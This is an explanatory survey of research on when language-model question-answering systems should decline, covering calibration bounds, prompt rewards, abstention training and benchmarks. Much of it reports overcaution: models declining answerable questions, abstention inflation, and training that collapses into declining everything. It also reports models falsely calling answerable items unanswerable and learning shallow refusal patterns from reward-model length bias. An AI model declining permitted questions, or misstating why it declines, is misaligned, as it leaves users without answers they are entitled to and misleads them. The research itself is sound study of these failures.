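Suppose the assistant answers 59 calibration questions at some threshold and gets all of them right. If its true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 right answers in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. That is under 5%, so the employer can rule out an error rate above 5% at the 95% confidence level. With n answers and no errors, the bound is

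upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 4.95% for 59 answers and 5.03% for 58, so 59 is the minimum. If one answer is wrong, the employer needs 93 answers. These totals include only the questions that the assistant answers. If it answers 70% of them, the calibration set needs about 85 questions to produce 59 answers.

If the employer tests many thresholds, one of them may look good by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the allowed 5% chance of a mistake by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, the employer needs 104 answers without an error instead of 59.

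Dong and Shinnou prove that a procedure of this kind works with any confidence score, even a poor one. With a poor score, the system has to decline more questions, or there may be no threshold that meets the target. They tested the procedure in July 2026 on seven older open models, using semantic entropy as the score. For each model, they split the questions at random into a calibration half and a test half, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives results for five of the models on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, using the exact bound described above. The coverage and error figures are averages over the splits that produced a threshold.

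| Model | Error rate if it always answers | Coverage, 5% target | Error rate, 5% target | Splits with no threshold, 5% target | Coverage, 10% target | Error rate, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 4.2% | 0 | 94% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62% | 4.0% | 0 | 99.9% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39% | 3.7% | 4 | 83% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 24% | 3.8% | 34 | 52% | 8.6% |
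| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 30% | 5.7% | 99 | 57% | 8.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B made more errors than Qwen2.5 14B when it always answered, yet it could answer more questions at the 5% target, so its confidence scores must have been better than Qwen's at distinguishing errors from correct answers. The choice of bound matters too. With the Hoeffding bound, a simpler formula, it would take 600 answers without an error to show an error rate of at most 5%, and six of the seven models never got a threshold for the 5% target.

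The experiments used a less strict correction for multiple thresholds than the proof, which may explain why a few averages were slightly above the target. The guarantee also depends on how the researchers judged correctness. They counted a trivia answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. Such a check might accept "16 weeks" when the right answer is "18 weeks", so an employer should have people verify the numbers in its calibration set.

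*When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, ICML 2026) applies a similar guarantee to quotations from the Qur'an and hadiths, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Language models sometimes misquote these texts. The system combines seven model outputs, some from different model families, and abstains when too many disagree with the majority. On a public competition's development data, it answered 56% of the cases and got 6% of those wrong. Different models are less likely to share an error than repeated samples from one model, but they may still share one that is common in their training text.

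### When new questions differ

The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the calibration questions, as if both came at random from the same pool. It also depends on the assistant staying the same, so the calibration results may no longer apply if the supplier updates the model or the employer changes the search step.

An employer could easily break the first assumption. If the personnel office writes the calibration questions by going through the handbook, the handbook will contain all the answers. Suppose the assistant meets its 5% target on these questions, with three errors in 60 answers. In use, employees also ask about things the handbook doesn't cover, and the assistant confidently answers ten of those questions and gets nine wrong. That brings the total to 12 errors in 70 answers, or 17%. The employer should therefore calibrate on questions that employees have really asked,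 including ones with no answer in the handbook.

Even a valid guarantee covers only the average over all answers. If 4% of the answers concern part-time staff and every one of them is wrong, the assistant can still meet a 5% error target. An employer that worries about one group of employees or one subject needs enough calibration questions about that group or subject to test it separately.

### Stating the rewards in the prompt

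An employer could also tell the model what each outcome is worth and let it decide whether to answer. I-CALM, a method that Zong and colleagues published in April 2026, does this in one prompt, without extra calls to the model. The prompt contains instructions to give an answer and a confidence number, and it sets the rewards at 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

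By the same kind of calculation as before, these rewards favor answering only when the chance of being right is above 70%. A model that judged its chances accurately and answered only in those cases would therefore be wrong on less than 30% of its answers.

The researchers tested the method on PopQA, a closed-book collection with many questions about obscure subjects. The table gives coverage, followed by the error rate among the answers. For the stated-confidence column, they set the threshold to match I-CALM's coverage.

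| Model | No instructions | Told it may say "I don't know" | Stated-confidence threshold | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53% | 29%, 22% | 56%, 32% | 56%, 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9%, 44% | 70%, 33% | 71%, 33% | 71%, 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96%, 68% | 0.2%, 12% | 45%, 57% | 45%, 52% |

I-CALM reduced the error rate for all three models, but the rate stayed above 30%. I-CALM was clearly better than the ordinary confidence threshold only for Llama. For GPT-5 mini, the threshold gave fewer errors at the same coverage. The simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had very uneven effects, and it made Llama decline nearly everything.

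Each part of the prompt affected GPT-5 mini. Without the rewards, coverage rose to 76% and the error rate to 43%. Without the request for a confidence number, coverage fell to 25%, and the model withheld many answers that would have been right. The principles also made the model more selective, although they don't specify how sure it should be.

The model evidently did not calculate expected rewards. When the researchers raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, the best policy was to answer only when more than 99% sure, but the error rate barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. They also raised the reward for "I don't know" to 40. Declining was then always the better choice, yet the model still gave about two-thirds of the answers it could get right. The rewards seem to work as a hint about how cautious to be. An employer who writes them into a prompt should measure how the model responds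 instead of assuming it will follow the best policy.

Telling a model what confidence threshold to use has similar problems. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence was below a given level. It abstained half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%, even when its measured confidence was 80%. Gemma rarely abstained with the same prompt, so the researchers had another model reword it 20 ways. With 13 of these versions, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the stated threshold was 100%.

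### Keeping the decision outside the model

An external threshold gives more direct control. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed training a model only to answer correctly and using a separate confidence check to decide when to abstain. The operator can then adjust the threshold for different uses without retraining the model.

They reason that a system can reduce errors at a given coverage either by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the system withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. If training had first corrected seven of those 16 errors, nine would remain, or 13%. The researchers found that one leading method for training models to abstain did better than a strong external check mainly because the training improved the answers. The method was no better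 than the check at choosing which answers to withhold.

They then combined accuracy training with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether an answer is right. At the same coverage, the combined method's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than the leading method's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, the combined method was slightly worse on average. The stronger argument for it is that it gives more control over coverage. Changing the abstention reward in the leading method and retraining usually moved coverage by less than five points.

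Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less reliable, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, so the researchers refitted the probe after training. A company should likewise recheck its threshold whenever the model changes. The company can use the external check without any training, but if it has no access to the model's internal activity, it must use semantic entropy or stated confidence instead of a probe. All the tests were closed-book, and the researchers left document-search systems for later work.

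### When a document makes the model more confident

Documents can raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues took questions with supporting passages from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and had a separate model rewrite the passages to support a plausible false answer. They then had three models answer each question 15 times under three conditions: no passage, the correct passage and the misleading one.

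With the misleading passage, the models often got nearly all 15 answers to a question wrong. These wrong answers were probably often identical, because each passage pointed to a particular false answer. In those cases, sampling more answers would only make the model look more certain.

The researchers looked more closely at questions that a model had mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly got wrong with a misleading one. The model's uncertainty, measured from the scores it gave to possible next words, stayed low or fell further even though the passage conflicted with its memory. In one example, they asked Qwen2.5 7B who the president of the United States was. Without a passage, its top score for a first word was 30.6, for "Joe". After it read a false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, its top score was 45.3, for the start of "Oliver".

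Unlike these rewritten passages, the handbook's full-time rule is true. But it also supplies a specific number and a familiar pattern, so it could raise the model's confidence in "16 weeks" or "eight weeks" in the same way. A handbook assistant can reasonably decline when its confidence is low, but when its confidence is high, it still needs a separate check that the handbook contains the rule in its answer.

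## Can models be trained to decline when evidence is missing?

Thresholds and evidence checks don't change the model itself. Developers, and companies that use models with downloadable weights, can instead train a model to decline when its documents lack the answer. A few thousand examples are often enough. The trained models do well on test questions built like their training examples, but much worse when the evidence is missing in some other way. Training can also produce a model that declines every question or none.

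### Three kinds of training signal

The table shows how three kinds of training could use the question about part-time leave. In each case the model receives the question and the handbook's full-time rule, and the developer knows that the rule doesn't answer the question.

| Signal | What the developer supplies | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A written reply: "The passages give no parental leave rule for part-time staff." | Makes that reply more probable |
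| Preference pair | The same reply, marked as preferred, and "Part-time staff get eight weeks," marked as rejected | Makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one |
| Reinforcement learning | A scoring program that gives 1 point for declining and 0 for naming a number of weeks | Has the model write several replies, then makes the higher-scoring ones more probable |

The training set also needs questions whose answers are in the passages, such as the full-time question with the reply "16 weeks". Otherwise declining would always be right, and the model could ignore the passages.

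Imitation is the simplest way to train a model to decline when evidence is missing. Preference pairs also show the model which mistake to avoid. Reinforcement learning doesn't need written replies, but it can only strengthen behavior the model already shows at least occasionally.

### Trust-Align

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, introduced an early method for text-grounded systems, Trust-Align, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They also proposed a measure of how well a model sticks to its documents:

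Trust-Score = (refusal score + answer score + citation score) ÷ 3

The refusal score measures whether the model answers answerable questions and declines the others. The answer score counts only correct facts that the documents contain, so a model gets no credit for facts it knows only from training. The citation score measures whether the cited documents support each statement and whether any citations are unnecessary.

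They built their preference pairs in four steps:

1. They took about 10,000 questions from three public collections and found five documents for each that covered the answer.
2. They mixed relevant and irrelevant documents to make about 70,000 combinations of a question and documents. In some, the documents resembled the right ones but lacked the answer.
3. GPT-4 wrote the preferred replies from the known facts, with citations. Where the documents lacked the answer, the preferred reply was a standard refusal.
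4. A small Llama 2 model answered all the questions and made errors in about 40,000 replies. The researchers kept the worst half as rejected replies, which left about 19,000 pairs.

The rejected replies were therefore mistakes that a model had actually made. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. FRONT is an earlier training method that teaches models to cite sources but doesn't teach them to decline.

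| Test | Questions that were answerable | Answered: prompt with two examples | Answered: FRONT | Answered: Trust-Align | Trust-Score: FRONT → Trust-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64% | 1% | 99% | 56% | 57 → 69 |
| QAMPARI | 30% | 4% | 100% | 22% | 19 → 55 |
| ELI5 | 21% | 0% | 99.5% | 16% | 27 → 45 |

The model declined almost every question with a prompt alone and answered almost every question with FRONT. Trust-Align brought the number of answers much closer to the number of answerable questions. It also made the model better at choosing which questions to answer, raising the refusal score from 18–42 to 64–71.

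The model needed the refusal examples to learn to decline. When Song and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from the training data, it answered every question on ASQA. The preference pairs mattered less for refusals. Llama 3 8B got slightly higher refusal scores on all three tests when it only imitated the preferred replies than when it also trained on the pairs. Preference training mainly improved its citations.

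### The same question with and without the evidence

A model trained on examples of refusals can learn to decline based on a question's wording instead of whether the documents answer it. If every training question about full-time staff came with an answer and every one about part-time staff came with a refusal, the model could get them all right by declining whenever it saw "part-time". It would then keep declining even after the company added a part-time rule to the handbook.

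Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, avoided this by training on three versions of each item. For the question about part-time leave, imagine a handbook that does have a part-time rule:

- The passages contain only the part-time rule, which grants ten weeks. The model should reply "Ten weeks."
- The passages contain both the part-time and full-time rules. The model should again reply "Ten weeks."
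- The passages contain only the full-time rule. The model should reply "Insufficient information."

The question is the same in all three versions, so the model can't use its wording to decide when to decline. The model can't rely on the full-time rule either, because that rule appears in one version it should answer and one it should decline. It can get all three right only by checking for the part-time rule.

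Training minimizes the sum of three losses, one for each version:

loss = ℓ(answer, support only) + ℓ(answer, support and distractor) + 0.5 × ℓ(refusal, distractor only)

Each ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right reply. Without the last term, a model that guesses when the evidence is missing has the same loss as one that declines, so training doesn't discourage guessing.

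Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,147 such sets and tested it on 863 other questions from four collections, with and without the supporting passages.

| Version of the model | Correct answers, evidence present | Answered anyway, evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to abstain if necessary | 30% | 33% |
| Trained on answers only | 66% | 100% |
| Trained on refusals only | 0% | 0% |
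| Trained on answers, plus refusals with another question's passages | 66% | 67% |
| Trained on all three matched versions | 66% | 0% |

The fourth row shows why the passages need to match the question. When the refusal examples used passages from a different question, the model learned to decline in some cases but still answered two-thirds of the questions that lacked evidence. On TriviaQA, whose simple factual questions a model may well be able to answer from memory, it answered 99% of them. Training with matching passages eliminated these answers on all four collections, with no clear loss of accuracy. It worked equally well on a Llama and a Mistral model, and almost as well when a different search method supplied the passages.

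The trained model did much worse when some of the evidence remained. Many questions needed two or more documents, and when the researchers left only one of them in place, the model still answered 83% of the time. It may have learned to answer whenever it found at least one of the documents it needed. A model following that rule would pass the main test but fail this one. The handbook question has some of the same difficulty, because the full-time rule concerns the right employer and the right benefit.

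### Training on partial evidence

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, included partial evidence in training. They gave each question four contexts with increasing amounts of evidence. For the question about part-time leave, these might be:

- Unrelated: the rule on sick pay. The model should abstain.
- Partial: the rule that full-time staff get 16 weeks. The model should abstain.
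- Sufficient: the same rule, plus one granting part-time staff half the full-time allowance. The model should reply "Eight weeks."
- Redundant: both rules, plus instructions for applying. The model should still reply "Eight weeks."

The method, Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training, compares the probability of the answer with the probability of abstaining. It penalizes the model unless abstaining is clearly more probable at the second level and the answer is clearly more probable at the third. It also penalizes the model if the answer's margin over abstaining shrinks too much at the fourth level.

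A simpler baseline, trained for comparison, used the same 2,400 questions and four contexts. It learned to produce a special token for insufficient evidence, without the penalties that link one level to the next. All versions used Qwen2.5 3B.

| Training | Unsupported answers, answerable samples | Unsupported answers, unanswerable questions | Began answering at the right level | Answered when the evidence was just sufficient |
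|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 24.8% | 77.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Simpler baseline | 8.1% | 10.1% | 78.1% | 93.0% |
| Boundary training | 8.3% | 9.5% | 80.7% | 83.3% |

Nearly all the improvement over answer-only training came from showing the model contexts with insufficient evidence, which both methods did. The extra penalties made the model slightly better at starting to answer at the right point and slightly reduced unsupported answers to unanswerable questions. But the model also more often failed to answer when the evidence was just sufficient, and it was more easily deterred by redundant material. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

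The model abstained in 93% of the unrelated and partial contexts combined. This isn't directly comparable to the 83% failure rate in the study by Li and colleagues, since the models and tests differ. But it suggests that developers who want a model to decline when evidence is partial should include examples of partial evidence in its training.

### The length of a refusal

Developers often use a reward model, which scores replies, to train another model or to choose among its drafts. If the reward model scores confident answers higher than justified refusals, a model trained with it will tend to learn to answer confidently when it should decline. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tried to build better reward models for law.

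Researchers gave four language models 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with various sets of passages to answer from. For some sets, they removed the supporting passage and everything else from its part of the source. The models correctly declined 95% of the time when random passages replaced the removed text, but only between 74% and 77% of the time when the replacements were passages on related topics found by three common search methods. A training set with only random passages would therefore leave out the related-topic cases, where models most need practice.

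The researchers then paired better replies with worse ones and found that the refusals were much shorter than the answers, which they had not intended. When the passages lacked the answer, the preferred refusals averaged 12 tokens and the rejected answers 104. When the passages contained the answer, the preferred answers averaged 94 tokens and the rejected refusals 11. A model could therefore learn to recognize a short, formulaic refusal without learning when the passages justify one.

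The usual scoring method makes this worse. It adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities. Each logarithm is negative, so longer replies tend to score lower. If every token had a probability of 90%, a 12-token refusal would have a total probability of 28% and a 104-token answer about 0.002%, so the refusal would score higher whatever the passages contained.

Franzone and colleagues rewrote the refusals and other rejected replies to make them closer in length and structure to the good answers. On pairs rewritten this way, the model Ministral-8B picked the better reply 59% of the time before training and 62% after training on the original legal pairs. Training on the rewritten pairs raised this to 82%, and adding general pairs from another collection raised it to 85%. The test refusals had also been rewritten, so part of the gain may come from the model's familiarity with the style of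 the rewrites.

Preference training also did far better than imitation on 156 legal test pairs, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points compared with two for imitation. Imitation makes the better reply more probable, but it may also make a similar bad reply more probable. But the test favors preference training because it measures exactly what that training optimizes. In the Trust-Align experiments, which tested the replies that models wrote, imitation taught refusals just as well. Franzone and colleagues did not test whether their reward models improve the answers that models write.

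### Rewarding justified abstention

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, used reinforcement learning to teach both grounded answers and abstention. The model must either quote the evidence it relies on or mark the evidence as insufficient. It earns points in stages:

- 0.5 for following the required format
- 1 more for judging correctly whether the evidence is sufficient
- if the evidence is sufficient and the model said so, further points for how closely its quotation and answer match the reference

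On the part-time leave question, the model earns 0.5 if it treats the full-time rule as sufficient evidence and answers "eight weeks", and 1.5 if it marks the evidence as insufficient. It also earns only 0.5 for declining the full-time question, so it can't do well by declining everything.

The researchers gathered passages with several search methods, then replaced the supporting passages with distractors in half the items. The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B on QASPER, which has questions about research papers, and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article. ARENA is an earlier reinforcement-learning method that doesn't reward abstention.

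| Version | QASPER: right answers | QASPER: right refusals | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: right refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, three examples in the prompt | 79% | 42% | 90% | 61% |
| Imitation | 62% | 67% | 84% | 44% |
| ARENA | 74% | 21% | 91% | 39% |
| Trust-Align | 37% | 61% | 11% | 97% |
| GRACE | 74% | 75% | 92% | 66% |

(Right answers are shares of the answerable questions, and right refusals are shares of the unanswerable ones.)

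GRACE had the best balance and greatly increased refusals on QASPER. However, GRACE and the imitation version were trained on questions from the test collections, while ARENA and Trust-Align used their own training data. The results were also less impressive for Llama 3.1 8B. On HotpotQA, GRACE raised the model's correct answers from 27% to 89% but cut its correct refusals from 89% to 45%.

A GRACE model may also mark the evidence as insufficient and then offer an answer from memory with a warning. Zhao and colleagues count this as a correct refusal. For the handbook assistant, this response would be closer to a hedge than a refusal, so an employer could have software delete the answer in these cases.

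### When a model never abstains in training

GRACE uses reinforcement learning to compare eight of the model's replies to each question. It subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If all eight replies to the part-time question name a number of weeks, each earns 0.5. No reply is above average, so the model learns nothing from the question. If one reply declines, it scores well above average, and training makes declining more likely.

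Zhao and colleagues argue that their graded points prevent identical scores within a group. This is true for questions with sufficient evidence, where the quality of the quotation and answer can vary. But replies to unanswerable questions earn no graded points, so if all eight replies in a group made the same mistake, they would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them. The GRACE prompt probably reduces this risk by giving the model the option to mark the evidence as insufficient.

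The reward used to train ARENA models doesn't account for missing evidence, so a model gains nothing by declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter ARENA model on 204 unanswerable HotpotQA questions, and it declined none of them.

### When penalties make a model decline everything

Training on the scoring rule with the error penalty L can cause the opposite failure. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that it can push a model toward declining every question, including those it can answer, even though a perfectly rational system would answer above the threshold and decline below it.

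Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L = 3 points, and declining earns 0. Half the training questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones right and 20% of the hard ones. Answering an easy question then earns 0.6 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 2.2. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, for an average of 0.3 points over all the questions. But the model uses much of the same internal processing to decide whether to answer either kind. Training on the hard questions reduces its general tendency to answer more than training on the easy ones increases it, so the model starts to decline both.

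To see why it then gets stuck, let p be the probability that the model answers a question and v the log-odds of answering, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Training changes v in proportion to

p(1 − p) × [(1 + L)q − L − β(v − v₀)]

Here q is the chance that the answer is right, so (1 + L)q − L is the average score for answering. The last term is an anchor that pulls v back toward its starting value, v₀, with strength β. Developers use such anchors to keep a model close to its original behavior.

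The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the reward and the anchor. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As the model stops answering, both the reward for answering easy questions and the pull back toward its original behavior weaken. Meanwhile, the average training score rises from −0.8 toward 0, which looks like progress. Che and colleagues call the result a collapse law because they also prove how fast the collapse happens. Under the simplest training method, the average loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ training time.

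The proof requires that answering everything loses points on average, that the questions share a limited internal signal for deciding whether to answer, and that the model has the option to decline during training. If each question had its own setting instead of sharing a signal, the model would learn the right threshold.

Che and colleagues tested this on closed-book questions with Qwen2.5 1.5B. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to under 1%. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and the median stayed at 100%, which is strong evidence that the penalties on hard questions caused the collapse. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, then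 partly recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

Scaling scores within a group, as GRACE does, can also distort the penalty for wrong answers. If seven of eight replies decline and one is wrong, the wrong reply gets a scaled score of about −2.6 whether the penalty was 1 or 9. If that one answer is right instead, it gets about +2.6. Once answers become rare, right and wrong answers therefore count equally. Training then rewards answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the designer chose a penalty of L = 9 to set the threshold for answering at 90%.

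Che and colleagues suggest that training with retrieved documents may avoid the collapse, because answering everything may no longer lose points on average. Whether it still does depends on the mix of questions. In the earlier batch of 100 handbook questions, always answering scored −36 at L = 3, so a training set like that would still meet the condition for collapse. GRACE's reward should be safer, because it counts declining an answerable question as a mistake, not as neutral.

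### Training confidence instead of refusal

The remedy that Che and colleagues propose is to take away the option of declining during training. The model must answer every question and also report its confidence, c, from 0 to 1. Its reward is

2 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is also 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last part, called a Brier score, is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. The system declines only after training, when an outside threshold rejects answers with low confidence.

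The reward for correctness is necessary because without it a model could score higher by getting worse. With the Brier score alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence earns 1. Adding the correctness reward raises the first model's average to 1.39 and leaves the second's at 1.

In the live tests, this training raised both coverage and accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The researchers read its confidence from its internal activity, so they didn't test whether it could state a reliable confidence number in words. Zhang and colleagues also train for accuracy and leave abstention to an outside threshold. At the same coverage, their error rates were eight and nine points lower than those of two other abstention-training methods.

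These were all closed-book tests. A developer building a handbook assistant could use the same labels as GRACE to train the model so that the number estimates whether the passages support the answer, but neither study tried this.

### New subjects

A model trained to decline on one set of questions may not decline as well on another. Song and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, trained with Trust-Align, on ExpertQA, which was not part of that training. It scored 54.9, just above GPT-4's 54.7, but it answered only 16% of the questions, while the published scores imply that about 31% were answerable. It must therefore have declined nearly half of the answerable ones, if not more. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, a Trust-Align model correctly answered only 11% of the answerable HotpotQA questions, although differences in the expected format may explain part of this low score.

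GRACE transferred better, but abstention improved little. After training on the other collection, Qwen3-4B correctly declined 59% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions, compared with 61% for the untrained model with three examples in its prompt.

Franzone and colleagues tested their reward models on American law. Ministral-8B improved from 54% to 70% on questions about housing statutes but only from 56% to 61% on bar exam questions, and two other models improved little or not at all. The models had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, with the relevant law supplied, so these results don't show whether the ability to recognize a justified refusal carries over to law.

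An employer with its own copy of an open model could reduce the transfer problem by training it on the employer's own documents. Foo and colleagues tested models by turning each fact in a handbook into a question and then withholding that fact. The same procedure could also produce matched training examples. The employer would need to keep closely related rules in the passages and set aside some sections of the handbook to test whether the model had learned more than the training examples.

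## What does declining cost, and when do systems decline too much?

Suppose a full-time employee asks the handbook assistant how much parental leave she gets. If the search step finds the right rule but the assistant replies that it found no answer, it has made a mistake, though a less visible one than inventing "eight weeks". She has to ask the personnel office for something the handbook states, and she may not use the assistant next time. Evidence checks, confidence thresholds and abstention training can all cause this error, so an employer that adds one of them needs to measure how often it happens.

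### Two errors, two measures

The table sets over-abstention beside the opposite error, missed abstention.

| | The assistant answers | The assistant declines |
|---|---|---|
| The context holds the answer | Correct, if it reads the passage properly | Over-abstention |
| The context lacks the answer | Missed abstention | Correct abstention |

Each error has its own rate:

over-abstention rate = answerable questions declined ÷ all answerable questions

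missed-abstention rate = unanswerable questions answered ÷ all unanswerable questions

A program that declines every question gets a perfect score on a test made up only of unanswerable questions, because its missed-abstention rate is 0%, but its over-abstention rate is 100%. The model that Li and colleagues trained only on refusals behaved this way. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of RAG systems, avoids this scoring problem by reporting both the correct abstention rate and the share of answerable questions that a model attempts.

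Some ways of declining also contain a claim. Without retrieval, the models in *DeclineCraft* responded to 32% of the unanswerable questions by denying the premise instead of admitting that they didn't know. With one search, that fell to 14%. The questions had answers in pages from after a cutoff date, so a denial could be false. A handbook assistant makes the same error if it replies that the company has no leave for part-time staff instead of saying that it doesn't know.

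### Rates by model

*LIT-RAGBench*, from March 2026, has 54 questions that a model can answer from the supplied passages and 60 on which it should abstain. Native speakers wrote the questions in Japanese about fictional companies and products, so that models couldn't answer from memory. A language model then translated them into English. Each model had instructions to answer from the passages and to state when it couldn't. The second pair of columns gives the share of the 60 abstention questions that each model got wrong.

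| Model | Over-abstention, Japanese | Over-abstention, English | Missed abstention, Japanese | Missed abstention, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15% | 37% | 5% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 22% | 40% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 22% | 23% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17% | 7% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 13% | 11% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 11% | 15% | 7% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 6% | 11% | 13% | 10% |
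| GPT-5 mini | 7% | 7% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 9% | 10% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 6% | 23% | 12% |
| GPT-5 nano | 7% | 2% | 23% | 18% |
| o3 | 2% | 7% | 18% | 17% |
| o4-mini | 2% | 7% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 9% | 20% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4% | 2% | 22% | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining questions it should not answer, but in English it also declined answerable questions most often. If 30 of 100 English questions lacked an answer, Claude Sonnet 4 would, at these rates, give one unsupported answer and decline about 26 answerable questions, while GPT-5 would give two unsupported answers and decline six or seven answerable questions. An employer would prefer Claude only if it placed a very high value on preventing that one extra error.

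Caution does not explain all the differences. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than GPT-5 on all four measures, so it was worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The sample is also small, so each answerable question changes a score by about two percentage points. But Claude wrongly declined eight questions in Japanese and 20 in English, a difference too large to dismiss. Since the questions were the same, the difference probably comes from the language or the translation.

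Splitting a long table across several passages in shuffled order is a common cause of over-abstention, and it is simple to fix. Models often declined in this case even though they had all the pieces. If the handbook lists leave by contract type in a long table, the employer can keep the table whole when software splits the text. The assistant would then answer more questions without giving more unsupported answers.

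These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones differ even more on the multiple-choice test in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), which covers Arctic science and includes an option to abstain. When the right answer was listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. Some of the abstentions were probably justified, since a model without knowledge of the subject can't determine whether the right answer is listed. But how often these models abstained depended far more on the model than on whether the right answer was listed.

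### Abstention inflation

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested whether merely offering models a way to decline makes them decline. They used 1,000 true-or-false items from two logic collections. Each item gives a conclusion and premises that settle whether it is true or false. Three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) answered the items once with only those two options and once with "Unknown" as a third.

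With the third option, the models abstained on 34.5% of the items, and their accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, abstaining on 69% of the harder collection as its accuracy dropped from 62% to 23%. The researchers call this abstention inflation. It barely occurred on ordinary four-option questions, where adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

They then removed the option to abstain and reran the items on which the models had abstained. The models got 66% of them right, but guessing between true and false would get 50%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a score of 66% means that it knew about 32% of the answers and guessed half of the remaining 68% correctly. Ling and colleagues make the same calculation and conclude that at least a third or so of the abstentions did not reflect a lack of knowledge.

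They also replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words such as "Cerulean", and the models chose those words nearly as often. The researchers take this as a sign that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. One model explained that it was choosing "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty", which is a sensible way to use an odd third option when unsure. A 66% chance of being right is also below the 75% threshold that applies when the penalty for an error is three times the credit for a correct answer, so declining all these items would have been better on average than answering them under that penalty.

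When asked why they had abstained, the models said in 95% to 100% of cases that the item was unanswerable, not that they couldn't solve it, but every item had a definite answer. A handbook assistant that replies "The handbook does not say" may therefore have failed to work out an answer that is there, and the employee will take the reply as a fact about her employer's rules.

The models still abstained more often when they should have. They chose "Unknown" on 85% of other items where it was the right answer, compared with 34.5% of answerable questions. But if 30 of 100 questions were unanswerable, those rates would produce about 26 correct abstentions and 24 mistaken ones, so the answer would be missing in only about half of the cases where the models abstained.

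Ling and colleagues recommend letting models reason for longer and wording prompts carefully, because doubt in a user's question can push a model toward abstaining. They also advise test designers to check how an "unknown" option affects results before adding one. Among the Gemma models they tested, the larger chat versions were less affected. Longer reasoning may just replace unnecessary abstentions with unsupported answers, since Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning models worse at noticing missing information. Excessive abstention could also affect claim checkers, which often choose among "supported", "contradicted" and "not found". An employer that uses one should test how often it rejects claims that the handbook supports.

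### What people do next

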